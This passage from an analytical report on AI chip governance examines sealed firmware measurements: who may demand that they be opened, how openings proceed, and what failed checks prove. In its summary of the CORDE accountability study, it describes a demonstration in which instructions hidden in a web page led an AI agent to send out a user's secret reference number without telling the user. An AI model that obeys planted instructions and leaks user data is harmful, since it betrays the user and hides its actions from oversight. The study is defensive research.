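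Sealed chip records have the same jurisdiction problem as key escrow. Hoyle and Mitchell note in *On solutions to the key escrow problem* that a warrant from one country usually has no force in another, that each country would need its own escrow agent, and that the countries may not trust each other. A chip that encrypted its records with a US agency's key might sell as badly abroad as companies expected Clipper to. The chips would probably need to accept a different arbiter's key in each country, and somebody would have to control who could change that key.

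For most oversight agreements, it may be best to combine two arrangements. The operator would keep the opening values and answer demands itself, but each report would also contain a copy of those values encrypted to an arbiter whose key several bodies share. Those bodies would use the key only if the operator refused a demand or lost its files. Camenisch and Shoup describe the same approach for fair exchanges, where two parties trade digital goods and involve a trusted third party only if one of them backs out.

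| Arrangement | If the operator refuses | Protection against abuse | Protection against theft | If the chip is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps r | Weak: depends on the penalty | Strong: nobody can open a report secretly without the operator's files | Strong: adds little to what the operator's own files reveal | No effect |
| Chip regenerates r | Medium: inspectors need the chip | Medium: needs a signed order and access to the chip | Medium: one seed opens all of one chip's reports | Records are lost unless someone has a copy of the seed |
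| Encrypted to one arbiter | Strong: the regulator already has the ciphertext | Weak: the arbiter can decrypt secretly | Weak: one key can open every site's reports | No effect |
| Three of five bodies hold shares | Strong, unless three bodies also refuse | Medium to strong: three must collude | Strong: a thief needs three shares | No effect if the bodies already have their shares |
| Slow or costly opening | Strong, but only for a limited number of reports | Medium: limits mass opening, not single cases | Medium: a thief must also pay, and the price falls over time | No effect if the regulator already has the capsule |

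## Who may demand an opening, and on what grounds

An oversight agreement must also specify who may ask the arbiter for an opening. The regulator in the data centre example is the obvious claimant. But the company running the site, its customers, the chip vendor and foreign governments could also have reasons to ask, and any of them could misuse what they learned.

### The claimants

If someone accuses the operator of running the flawed release in March, it can clear its name by opening its March reports and showing that its chips ran release 5. It needs nobody's permission as long as it holds the opening values. But it could open only the reports that help, so a company with 9,400 clean chips and 600 bad ones could publish just the 9,400 clean reports. A voluntary opening should therefore count as evidence only if it covers every chip in the hall for the whole period. Other operators might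 object even then, because once a few companies open their records voluntarily, the ones that don't will look guilty.

A cloud customer wants to know whether the chips it rented were running the flawed firmware release while they processed its data. Customers who use confidential computing can already get exact measurements from their own GPUs, so the right to demand an opening matters mainly to those who kept no reports or received sealed ones. A competitor could abuse this right by renting one GPU for an hour, alleging a grievance and learning from a single opening what firmware the whole hall runs. The operator and its other customers would object to revealing that much. A yes-or-no answer about the flawed release, covering only the hours the customer paid for, would usually be enough.

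The chip vendor needs to find out who is running a faulty release, and may have to defend itself when an operator blames the firmware for an accident. It could also use the records to see which customers replace its software with their own, and then charge those customers more or withdraw support.

Nvidia already gathers some data from its customers by contract. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) must use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server telemetry and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales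 to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tool can also track chips for US government audits. A foreign operator might therefore treat a demand from Nvidia as one from the US government.

A domestic regulator has to find the flawed chips and make sure the operator fixes them. But it might open everything in the hope of finding something, or pass what it learns to an intelligence agency or a favoured national company. Operators would object most strongly if the regulator were also the arbiter, because it would then rule on its own requests.

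A court may serve as the arbiter, and it also handles demands from private parties. If a cloud customer sues because someone stole its model, the judge could order the operator to open the records for the machines involved. A company might sue a rival mainly to see its records, and evidence from a trial can end up in public files. Judges can reduce these risks by letting only the other side's lawyers see a document, but they have less power over a foreign government that denies their jurisdiction over its chips.

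A treaty inspectorate would open records to assure each member state that the others were keeping an agreement. Its weakness is that its staff may be disloyal. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. A state that expects the same from AI inspectors will want them to see as little as possible.

A rival state has a great deal at stake, since a treaty exists largely to reassure it, but operators would trust it less than any other claimant. It could use opened records to plan attacks on firmware with known flaws, or file repeated demands to disrupt a competitor's work.

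The right to demand an opening doesn't have to include the right to see the measurements. A rival state could file a demand, the arbiter could rule on it, and an inspector could examine the measurements and report only whether they complied with the agreement. This arrangement would also suit vendors and customers. A regulator needs to see more, because it has to order repairs.

### The grounds

A claimant also needs a reason. Five grounds are plausible, and each calls for a different amount of evidence and a different scope:

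| Ground | What has to exist first | Reasonable scope | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | A draw that neither side controls | A small, fixed number of reports | Secrets leak slowly from innocent operators |
| Reported incident | A dated event, such as a missing usage log | The chips involved, for the days around the event | Someone stages or invents the incident |
| Newly found flaw | The hash of the flawed release and proof of the flaw | A yes-or-no answer for every chip | Repeated questions narrow down the release |
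| Conflicting evidence | Two records that can't both be right | The reports in conflict | The mistake is in the other record |
| Formal accusation | A signed statement from a named party, with its evidence | Whatever the evidence supports | Harassment |

A newly discovered flaw should be the easiest of these grounds for operators to accept, because the regulator asks every company the same question about the same hash and accuses no one. A demand based on conflicting evidence is more accusatory, but both sides can still examine the evidence. For example, a power meter might show heavy use in a hall during an outage that the operator had declared.

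The main advantage of random selection is that it requires no suspicion. If a regulator opened records only when it suspected something, every demand would be an accusation and would reveal part of what the regulator knew. Suppose an engineer reports that hall 3 ran unapproved firmware on the night of 14 March. A demand for hall 3's reports from that night could lead the company straight to the engineer. News of the demand could also frighten the company's customers, even if the company is innocent. If the regulator instead opens 20 reports a month at random from every site, an opening doesn't imply anything about the company. Both sides also get regular practice with the procedure.

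Neither side should be able to influence which reports are randomly selected for opening. The regulator and the operator could each commit to a random number, then reveal both and use the sum to pick the reports. This stops the regulator from targeting a company and claiming the choice was random, but it also stops the regulator from disguising an opening prompted by an engineer's tip as a random pick.

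One solution is to let the regulator choose a few additional commitments to open each month without giving a reason. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, similarly let each side make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear facilities without alleging a violation.

Physical inspections have to be unpredictable for another reason. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the US bill describes on-site audits only as "periodic". Rehman argues that they must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the company can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Advance notice does less harm with sealed reports, because the regulator already has the commitments in its archive.

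When a demand rests on suspicion, the claimant chooses the target. Filing a demand takes little effort, and a single opened report can reveal the firmware of a whole hall. Without a threshold, a rival could file a demand every week until it had seen every firmware release the operator used. The claimant should therefore have to sign a statement of specific, dated facts that would be surprising if the operator had followed the rules.

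The scope of an opening should match those facts. If the usage log for hall 3, which has 1,200 chips, is missing for 14 March, the arbiter might open only the driver measurements for those chips from the week ending that day. That is 8,400 reports, or about 0.2 per cent of the year's total. The arbiter could also ask for yes-or-no proofs first and order a full opening only if the answer is yes or the operator doesn't reply.

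Requiring a threshold of evidence for demanding an opening also makes it fairer to penalise refusal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that inspectors can presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. An operator could reasonably object to that presumption if anyone could demand an opening without evidence.

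### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for demands based on suspicion. Any member state can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The request must stay within the scope of the Convention and include the information that prompted the concern.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), rather than the accusing state, search the site. The accusing state may propose an observer. The inspected state can turn the observer down, but the refusal goes into the final report.

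An inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council stops it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 out of 41, and the two states concerned can't vote. The Council may block a request only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right and should bear some of the cost.

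The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at the point of entry. It can negotiate the boundary of the site, but must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival. Meanwhile, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

Once the inspectors are inside, the inspected state can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals, or let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

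These measures have close equivalents in a sealed report. Separate commitments let the operator open the firmware hash while keeping its settings sealed. The zero-knowledge check for a flawed release resembles a chemical test that gives only a yes or no. An operator that doesn't want to open a report could offer this check instead to settle the concern.

The Convention's short deadlines therefore matter less for chips. But if the operator holds the opening values, the arbiter should order it to preserve them as soon as the claimant files. Inspectors under the Convention take a similar precaution when they watch a site's gates while the parties negotiate its boundary.

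No challenge inspection has ever taken place. After reports of chlorine attacks in Syria in 2014, the OPCW instead sent a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government's agreement. The threat of an inspection may have deterred cheating. Governments may also consider the public accusation involved in requesting one too damaging to make, in which case the procedure offers no protection. A system of sealed measurements that relied on formal accusations alone could also go unused, which is another argument for routine random openings.

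### What regulators can demand today

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose AI models for documents and any additional information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. If the answer is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model and request access to it, including the source code. Providers that fail to comply risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

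These powers might extend to chip firmware in some cases. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the Commission could argue that it needs chip measurements to check this. However, a separate cloud company that only hosts the model does not share this duty. The Act does not require anyone to seal a measurement or keep an opening value.

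The Act is a better model for limiting such a demand. It allows national authorities to see the source code of a high-risk AI system only after a reasoned request, only if they need it to assess the system, and only once other tests and audits have proved insufficient. An oversight agreement could likewise allow a full opening only as a last resort, if yes-or-no proofs are not enough.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling AI chips to China, may soon become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by a voice vote according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), or by 42 votes to 0 according to Legis1. Faisal reported that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress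 had not released the final text by 4 December.

The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June would let the Commerce Department do three things:

- verify who owns an exported chip and where it is
- keep a record of each chip's location and current user
- require anyone who designs, makes, sells or guards the chips to supply the information needed for that record

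None of these is a power to demand firmware measurements. The closest provision allows the information for the record to include "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". If the department chose a location check that runs in firmware, it might argue that the firmware version was essential. Even then, the amendment's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

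The attestations in Huizenga's amendment are periodic statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for, not signed reports from chips, despite the similar wording. The company is either headquartered in the US or one that the department considers reliable. On-site audits and location pings are alternatives to these statements.

An earlier version of the bill came slightly closer to the subject of sealed measurements. According to Congress.wiki, the text introduced in May 2025 would have had the department study workload verification, which checks what people are using a chip for. The list in Huizenga's amendment omits these methods, though it allows others that the department considers appropriate.

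### The dispute over back doors in Nvidia chips

China's reaction to proposals for chip tracking suggests that it would resist letting a foreign-controlled body demand openings. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and statements by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence of a back door.

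Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that they never should, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety campaign page supporting the bill, quotes his slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

Huizenga's amendment does not ban kill switches or mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, although the Center for AI Safety says the bill explicitly forbids them. Under the amendment's rules of construction, nothing in the section directs the department to require such mechanisms, and a suspicious foreign buyer would notice that this is weaker than a ban.

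Nvidia's position on tracking now looks more flexible. Its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could implement the tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's trade association had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia never put anything in writing, but the new requirement to use Fleet Intelligence is public.

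Beijing hasn't softened its position. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

An opening key is much less dangerous than a kill switch. Its holder can't stop or locate the chip, and learns only what firmware the chip ran in the past. But if China's regulator objected to features that nobody had shown to exist, it would probably object to one that the vendor openly documented.

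The dispute is imperfect evidence, because it was also part of a trade conflict in which China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. China might accept a treaty that gave it an equal say over openings. For ordinary exports, the most acceptable design is probably one where the operator keeps the opening values and the chip contains no foreign key. A foreign party could then ask for an opening but not perform one.

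### Holding the arbiter to account

An arbiter with its own key could open records secretly, so other people need a way to check on it. The simplest is for the arbiter to publish how many demands it received and granted, the grounds for them, and how many records it opened. If openings rose from 3 a year to 300, outsiders could ask why. The US federal courts publish similar figures for wiretap orders every year.

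A published count of openings doesn't show whether any particular opening was justified, and a dishonest arbiter could leave some out. In a country with only one or two large AI sites, a count of one also almost identifies the company, so the arbiter might publish its figures a year late.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a stronger check on secret surveillance orders in US courts. When a judge issues an order, the judge also posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, so everyone can see that an order exists. The judge opens the commitment when secrecy is no longer needed. The courts can also compute joint statistics without showing one another their individual orders.

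An arbiter for AI chips could do the same by sealing its own decisions. Each commitment would cover the claimant's name, the grounds, the chips and the dates. Beside it would be a readable publication date, perhaps two years later. If the order was still secret after that date, everyone would know that the arbiter had missed its deadline. The operator could also check an order against the ledger before opening anything.

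*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) applies commitments to decision procedures. An authority commits to its procedure in advance and later proves in zero knowledge that it used this procedure in a particular case. One example is the US visa lottery, where applicants otherwise have to trust that the draw is fair. The method would suit the random selection of reports, which a program can do. It would help little in deciding whether an engineer's testimony meets the threshold for demanding an opening, because that requires human judgement.

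These methods still depend on the arbiter recording what it does. A better rule would make the record a condition of the opening. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built and tested a system with such a rule, called CORDE. It protects the data that people give to an AI service, not the measurements of chips. The service runs in a protected virtual machine, and data leaves it as follows:

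1. An AI agent needs to send something out, such as a web search based on the user's prompt.
2. The service writes a declaration of the exact contents, the recipient and the reason, and sends it to a log in a separate protected machine.
3. The log stores the declaration under the next number in that user's sequence and confirms this to the service.
4. The service sends the data, which must match the declaration.

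When users ask for their records, the log signs the number of the latest entry, so they can tell if any are missing. Users also check that the service writes to the same log they read, in case the company keeps two versions.

In a demonstration with invented data, instructions hidden in a web page tricked the agent into sending out a user's secret reference number. The agent's reply to the user didn't mention this, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the secret.

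Shiina and colleagues also used an Nvidia H100 to run 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents make many calls to outside services. The average time per task rose 0.44 per cent, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside server matched an entry in the log.

The percentage is small partly because each task took more than two minutes. The time per entry, which averaged 43 milliseconds, is more relevant to an arbiter. Under heavy load, the log could store about 877 entries a second. At that rate, it could record the opening of three months of daily reports from 10,000 chips, or 900,000 reports, in about 17 minutes.

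To adapt the design, the arbiter could keep its key in a protected machine that decrypts an opening value only after the log has confirmed an entry with the report, the recipient and the grounds. The operator would read the log in place of the user, perhaps after a delay if the investigation has to stay secret at first.

However, CORDE's assumptions are less safe here. Shiina and colleagues assume that the company running the service avoids misconduct that its users could detect, because it needs their trust. A government arbiter might not mind if an operator detected its misconduct. They also assume that the protected machine is secure against its owner, but an arbiter could try a physical attack such as TEE.fail on a machine in its own building. If several bodies held shares of the key, each could check the log before contributing its share, so a secret opening would require enough of them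 to break the rule together.

If too many of the log's machines crash at once, CORDE doesn't restore the log, and users can no longer verify their old records. An arbiter could stage such a crash to hide an improper opening, but it would gain little if each body with a share of the key kept its own copy of the log.

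## How an opening is carried out

No AI chip has a sealed record to open yet, so this section takes the procedure from a scheme for nuclear declarations and recent proposals for monitoring data centres. In both, one side first commits to everything and later discloses selected parts.

### A nuclear declaration opened site by site

Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow for a deadlock in talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear and missile sites at the start. North Korea feared that the list would show American forces what to bomb if the talks collapsed. With the escrow, North Korean diplomats would commit to the whole list by handing over a single hash, short enough to write on a piece of paper. They would then reveal the sites one at a time as the talks advanced.

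The hash is the root of a hash tree that has a leaf for every point on a map grid. The grid covers six degrees of latitude and seven of longitude, with a point at every minute of arc, or roughly every mile, for a total of 6 × 7 × 60², or 151,200 points. Each point has two grid numbers of nine binary digits, and these 18 digits determine a path from the root to the point's leaf, with 0 for one branch and 1 for the other. The leaf contains a commitment either to the details of a site or to nothing. Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the leaves would be empty, but an outsider couldn't tell which ones.

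The empty leaves make the tree far larger than one containing only the real sites, but they let North Korea prove that a place is not in its declaration. Suppose the United States suspects an undeclared site and sends its coordinates. North Korea proves whether the leaf for that point contains a site, which takes 18 helper hashes and reveals nothing about any other point. If the leaf contains a site, North Korea declared it from the start, and inspectors can visit it later as planned. If not, a special inspection has to establish that nothing forbidden is happening there. Leaving a site out is risky because North Korea can't add it afterwards.

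The details of each site also come in levels. The first message contains the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with a hash of a second message. The second lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site, and North Korea could withhold it until shortly before an inspection.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies the idea to individual warheads. Every move or repair produces a new commitment, with a separate leaf for each field, such as the date, the location and the operation. The other country picks a record and the fields it wants to see at agreed intervals. In the prototype, checking the opened fields took 77 milliseconds.

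A partial opening can reveal more than the fields it covers. For instance, a warhead doesn't travel for a repair, so if the opened operation is a repair, the other country also learns the warhead's previous location, even though the earlier record is still sealed. Chip reports with a startup counter would leak information in the same way. If the count is the same on Monday and Tuesday, the chip hasn't restarted, so opening Monday's report also reveals Tuesday's firmware. An arbiter should consider such inferences when deciding how much to open.

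### Data-centre traffic and a controlled room

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a commitment to all the data that enters or leaves an AI data centre. Network taps on the cables hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of what the taps send, so the operator can check that they send nothing else.

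The operator stores the traffic itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,260 petabytes of storage a year in the worst case. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre of that size. Nobody has tested the complete design yet.

When the verifier challenges a hash, the operator has to find the data that went into it. In one example, each hash covers 150 network frames, and each frame carries one token (a word or part of a word) of a chatbot's output. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. Without an index of which tokens each hash covers, the operator could have the right data and still fail the challenge. An operator with millions of sealed chip reports would also need an index that links each report to its measurement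 and opening value.

The verifier never sees the data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a controlled room inside the data centre where computers examine it:

1. The verifier sends the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching data and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Three groups of computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party, check the data against the hashes.
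4. They rerun the AI computation and check that it followed the rules.
5. They compare verdicts and, if they agree, send a short result to both sides.

A challenge can fail in three ways. If the data is missing or doesn't produce the right hash, the operator fails outright. If the hash is right but the rerun gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the computation, or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides have to investigate. If the computers disagree with each other, no verdict is released from the room, and the disagreement needs investigating.

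Opening a chip report is simpler because there is no AI computation to rerun. The inspector only has to recompute a commitment and look up a hash.

What a successful opening proves depends on who made the record. North Korea would write its own declaration and could lie in it, so inspectors would still have to visit each site. In the data-centre design, the hashes come from taps that the verifier relies on. A sealed report comes from the chip's root of trust, so a successful opening is only as reliable as the chip.

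### How many records to open

An inspector doesn't need to open every record to find widespread cheating. Suppose a fraction p of the records are false and the inspector checks k of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of picking an honest record, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges when 0.1 per cent of the records are false. The chance that all the challenges miss the false records is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 96 per cent. This barely depends on the size of the archive, so 3,200 challenges would work about as well for 3.65 billion reports as for the 3.65 million in the data centre example.

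The operator must have committed to the records before the draw, and each check must reliably detect a false record. A sealed report could count as false if the operator can't open it or if the opened measurement contradicts the property claim.

| Random openings | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 240 (20 a month for a year) | 91% | 21% |
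| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,200 | Practically certain | 96% |

Random checks are likely to miss a brief violation. If the operator tampered with 100 chips for one day, only 100 of the year's 3.65 million reports would be false. The 3,200 openings would have about an 8 per cent chance of finding at least one, and raising that to 95 per cent would require about 110,000 openings. But if a missing usage log pointed to the date, the inspector could find all 100 by opening that day's 10,000 reports.

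### Opening one chip's report

Suppose the arbiter orders the operator to open the driver measurement in chip 4,017's report for 3 March. The inspector could proceed as follows:

1. Select the report. The inspector takes it from the regulator's archive and tells the operator the chip, the report number and the component.
2. Verify the signature and the time. The saved certificates should lead back to the vendor, the nonce should be the one the regulator sent that day, and the timestamp should agree.
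3. Receive the measurement m and the opening value r, along with any helper hashes.
4. Recompute the commitment and compare it with the one in the signed report.
5. Compare m with the reference values.

The signature check comes before the operator reveals anything, because opening a forged report would expose a secret without producing any evidence.

In the small Pedersen example, m = 5 and r = 4 reproduce the published commitment, C = 3. If the operator sent r = 5 by mistake, the inspector would get 6 in the fourth step. The inspector couldn't tell from this result whether m or r was wrong, or whether the error was deliberate.

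Finally, the inspector should check m against the approved list in force on 3 March to see whether the chip's claim was true at the time. The inspector should also check m against today's list of flawed releases to see whether the chip was running firmware with a flaw that nobody knew about then.

### Disclosure in stages

The operator cannot make a measurement secret again after an inspector has seen it, and should therefore disclose as little as possible at first, as in the nuclear scheme.

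The first stage would be to open the record for a single component. When the flaw is in a known driver release, the driver measurement shows whether the chip was running that release, and the other 63 records can stay sealed.

The second stage would be to open the full set of measurements. An inspector might need them to compare affected and unaffected chips if the driver turns out to be sound but the usage log is still missing.

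The firmware image would come last, when a hash matches no known release or investigators suspect an undocumented flaw. The inspector would first check that the image produces the opened measurement.

An image consists of machine code, which is hard to read, so the inspector may also want the source code. To confirm that the source is genuine, the inspector has to build an identical image from it. *Kettle* (2026), a system for proving how software was built, publishes its own releases so that anyone can rebuild them from source and confirm the measurement. A chip vendor would need to make its firmware builds equally repeatable. Otherwise, a harmless difference, such as a date inserted during the build, would change the hash.

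Where an opening should take place depends on what it reveals. The operator could send the measurement of a publicly released driver to the inspector's office by encrypted message, since it would reveal only which release the chip was running. Custom settings and unpublished firmware are better examined in a controlled room on the operator's premises.

That room could be much simpler than the one Cankaya describes. Cankaya's computers have to rerun large AI models, and they handle model weights and customer data, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. An ordinary computer can measure a firmware image and compare hashes, and it could report only "known good", "known flawed" or "unknown".

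Arms-control researchers have built similar equipment for nuclear warheads. Cankaya cites CIVET, which analyses radiation measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. Inspectors see only whether the warhead passed.

A one-word result is not enough if experts need to search the firmware for an unknown flaw. They would have to read the code inside the room, and the two sides would have to agree on what notes the experts could take out.

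### What each result justifies

An opening can end in five ways:

| Result | What it shows | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Known good release | The chip started with firmware that has no documented flaw | Ending the inquiry into this component, but keeping the record in case someone finds a flaw later |
| Known flawed release | The chip was exposed to the flaw | Ordering an update, looking for signs that someone used the flaw, and checking nearby chips |
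| Unknown hash | The measurement is not on the inspector's lists | Asking the vendor and operator to identify it, then demanding the firmware image |
| Values that don't match the commitment | The operator has not opened the report | Giving the operator a chance to correct the values, then treating the failure as a refusal |
| No answer | Nothing about the firmware | Using an escrowed copy if there is one, or imposing the penalty for refusal |

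A release with a known flaw is not proof of wrongdoing, because the regulator in the data centre example had approved it. The inspector would still have to find out whether anyone had exploited the flaw. A gap in the usage log would be evidence that someone had, and a complete log would suggest that nobody had.

An unknown hash may belong to custom firmware or to a release missing from the inspector's files. It is more serious if the chip reported "approved firmware", because the chip should report that only when the measurement is on the approved list. Unless the inspector's copy of the list is out of date, the report was false, and the regulator has reason to doubt every other report from chips of the same design.

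The inspector should also distinguish between two kinds of mismatch. If m and r don't reproduce the commitment, the inspector still doesn't know what the chip was running. If they do, but m differs from the reference values, the opening has succeeded, and the remaining question is why the measurement is unusual.

### Innocent causes

Measurements can change for harmless reasons. NVIDIA describes an example in an advisory about some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. To avoid replacing GPUs unnecessarily, the company repairs certain memory faults by blowing fuses inside the chip, which permanently switches off the faulty memory channel. The GPU then works normally, but the repair changes its hardware measurements. Driver versions before 550.127.05 didn't recognise the change as legitimate, so repaired GPUs failed attestation.

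A property report would be little help here, because a repaired GPU and one with altered firmware would both fail the check. With sealed measurements, an honest operator could open the firmware records to show that the firmware was unchanged, and then open the hardware record that caused the failure. The vendor could confirm the repair. Because blown fuses are permanent, the new hardware measurement should also appear in every later report from that chip.

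Other failures have more ordinary causes. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists expired certificates and missing reference files, and says that a mismatch can come from incorrect settings as well as from altered software or harmful activity. The version for Python users adds that a network fault may make a reference file unavailable, and that running a GPU in developer mode can cause a mismatch. An inspector might readily accept a network fault as an explanation, but would want to know why a chip in a production data centre was in developer mode.

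Nvidia advises users who get a mismatch to reset the device, reload the driver and try again. This makes sense for a customer who wants a working GPU, but in an investigation, a reset could erase evidence still in the chip's memory. Resetting the chip now also wouldn't help investigators find out why a report from months earlier didn't match.

Ordinary servers have similar problems. *PRA-TLS* (2026) reports that Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms in systems monitored with Keylime. For nuclear inspections, *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution* notes that anomalies normally have innocent causes and that a separate process determines their significance.

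The operator can also make a mistake during the opening, such as sending the opening value for report 212 instead of report 213 or putting the measurement in the wrong format. Letting the operator try again is safe because the commitment is binding, so a few extra attempts don't help it find a false opening.

Minor file damage does not excuse an operator from opening a report. If a disk error changed one bit of a 128-bit salt, the operator could flip each bit in turn until the commitment matched, which would take at most 128 attempts. If four bits were wrong, there would be about 10.7 million combinations, which a laptop could try in seconds.

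A faulty chip could also have computed the commitment incorrectly. To rule this out, the operator should recompute each commitment when the chip makes it and report any error that day. If it reports no error then, it shouldn't be able to blame the chip later.

### When a failure counts as a breach

Cankaya warns that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but the checks won't deter cheating if an operator can dismiss every fault as a malfunction. Cankaya therefore recommends testing the system to learn which faults are normal, and agreeing in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice.

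Cankaya doesn't specify the steps. For sealed chip reports, they might be:

1. The operator has a week to correct its answer.
2. If the answer is still wrong, the arbiter uses an escrowed copy of the opening value, if one exists.
3. If there is no usable copy, the operator explains the failure with evidence from before the demand, such as a dated repair record.
4. The vendor or an independent laboratory tests the explanation, examining the chip if necessary.
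5. If the failure remains unexplained, the arbiter treats it as a refusal and applies the agreed penalty.

Evidence from before the demand is more convincing because the operator had less reason to invent it. In Perry and Zhukov's scheme, the state declares an exception as soon as it occurs. In their example, Russia moves a warhead by train, and the treaty requires the journey to take 72 to 80 hours. A blizzard delays the train by 24 hours, so Russia can't prove the journey followed the rules. It marks the record as an exception and opens the field that explains why. The United States can then accept the explanation or refer the case to a joint commission. A data centre operator could declare a memory repair in the same way.

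Normal failure rates would help the arbiter recognise an unusual number of faults. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on data from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day. The arbiter could therefore treat five missing reports in a day as normal but would need an explanation for 500.

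The same reasoning applies to lost opening values. Suppose the agreement allows one in 10,000 to be lost, and the arbiter orders 8,400 reports from hall 3 to be opened, covering the week before an incident. If losses were random, usually one or none of the values would be missing. Three or more would be missing about one time in 20, and 40 would be practically impossible.

Losses aren't always random, though. One failed disk could have held the opening values for the whole hall, so 40 losses might still be accidental. In that case the inspector should ask to see the disk and check whether the operator had recorded its failure before the demand arrived.

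## How far sealed measurements restore regulatory forensics

Regulatory forensics means reconstructing, after an incident, which chips ran which firmware and settings, and when. How much a regulator can reconstruct depends mostly on what the chips reported before the incident.

### One invented incident under three kinds of reporting

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips in eight halls of similar size. Its permit allows at most 500 chips to work together on one job, and the firmware enforces that limit. The regulator has approved six firmware releases, and each chip sends one report a day.

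In January, 300 chips in hall 6 are on release 4 and all the others are on older releases. Hall 6 moves to release 5 on 1 February, and the rest of the site follows by the end of March. On 3 April, the 1,200 chips in hall 3 go back to release 4 and stay on it until 20 June. On 1 October, a security researcher shows that release 4 disables the 500-chip limit. By then the regulator's archive holds 2.73 million reports for the year.

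If the chips have always disclosed their exact measurements, the regulator can search the archive for release 4 and within minutes find 9,300 reports from hall 6 in January and 94,800 from hall 3 in the spring. It doesn't need the operator's help or have to tell the operator about the search. It can also follow up on whatever it notices, such as a settings hash in hall 3 that changed on the same morning as the firmware.

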